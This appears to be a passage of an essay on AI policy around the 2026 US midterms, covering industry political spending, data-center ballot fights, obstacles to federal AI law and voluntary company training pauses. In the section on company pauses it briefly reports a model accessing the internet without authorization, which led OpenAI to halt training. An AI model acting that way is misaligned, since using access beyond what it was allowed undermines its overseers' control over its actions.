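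Both networks also spent little after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Two reasons have been given, and both could be true. The Intercept thought the networks held back because they had seen how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said that money goes further in primaries, where fewer voters know the candidates (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

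In the local votes on data centers, the industry and its allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group opposes data centers and may have exaggerated, but the results would be remarkable even if the spending gap were much smaller. Spending seems to matter less when people vote directly on the question and can see the building site.

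### Why broad support has produced little federal law

In May 2025, Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicted that public anger over AI would lead to new rules, as it had with earlier technologies. The public did become angry, and by the midterms two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. But the United States still had no broad federal law on AI safety, and the government had to use export controls when it wanted to block Fable 5.

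This can be explained without dependence, because many people want AI regulated but care more about other things. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 70 of every 100 voters want mandatory safety tests and 30 don't, but only 3 of the 70 and 1 of the 30 would change their vote over it. A politician who supports the tests gains a net 2 votes. If an industry group then runs ads about his record on crime that lose him 3 votes, he is better off keeping quiet, even though 70% of voters agree with him. If a disaster doubled the number of people on each side who would change their vote, he would gain 4 votes and still come out ahead after losing 3 to the ads.

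Voters may also have little confidence that either party would regulate AI well. In the Pew survey from February, most Democrats and most Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. Annenberg asked Americans that winter whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump, and AI regulation had the highest share answering "about the same", at 24%. Voters who think both parties would handle AI equally badly have no reason to choose between them on that issue. Opinions had probably changed somewhat by November, after Democrats had campaigned against data centers for months.

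Voters also disagree about who should be mainly responsible for making AI safe. In a Verasight poll, 43% said the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. Most of these voters wanted significant regulation, but many apparently saw it as a backup to the companies' own efforts. Speaker Johnson's view that safety is the companies' job is therefore closer to voters' views than the polls on regulation make it seem.

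Blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. The president can veto a bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So an industry that had lost most of the public could still block a bill if it kept the support of 41 senators, or of the president and just over a third of either chamber.

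Members who want regulation also disagree about what it should require. A federal law that replaced state laws might be stricter than most of them but weaker than California's. Some members could vote against it because they thought it did too little, and others because they thought it did too much.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing bills on electricity costs, independent safety assessments of advanced AI and companies' liability for harm. Trump can veto any of them, though requests from chatbot users are unlikely to be his reason if he does. If Democrats dropped the bills after complaints from people who feared losing AI tools, that would be much better evidence for the claim than anything that happened in 2026.

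States have found it easier to act. Colorado, California and New York passed AI laws before the election. In Florida, the new Republican governor, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting him.

### When companies paused on their own

While the government refused to slow AI down, two of the leading companies briefly slowed their own development. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August 2026 in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. After a model accessed the internet without authorization, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with new rules that keep its most advanced training jobs off the live internet.

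Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had prompted it. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

None of these pauses removed a product. A programmer who was using Claude Fable 5.2 on November 29 could use it the same way on December 1. She only had to wait a few weeks longer for its successor. If the successor would have been worth $10 a month more to her, a six-week delay would cost her about $15, and because she had never tried it, she would have to imagine it to notice the loss. Users of GPT-4o knew what they had lost, so they could write thousands of posts about it.

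By the same calculation, a two-year pause would cost her $240, and more if several better models would otherwise have come out in that time. Anthropic's halt on new releases is also a little closer to a loss than its delay in training, because customers may already be counting on a finished model.

A company that pauses bears most of the burden itself, because it risks losing ground to its competitors. Amodei had said in September that voluntary action by one company wouldn't be enough, and the size of Anthropic's delay supports his view. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, no doubt partly because everyone else kept going. These pauses were too short to show whether customers or investors would tolerate a long one.
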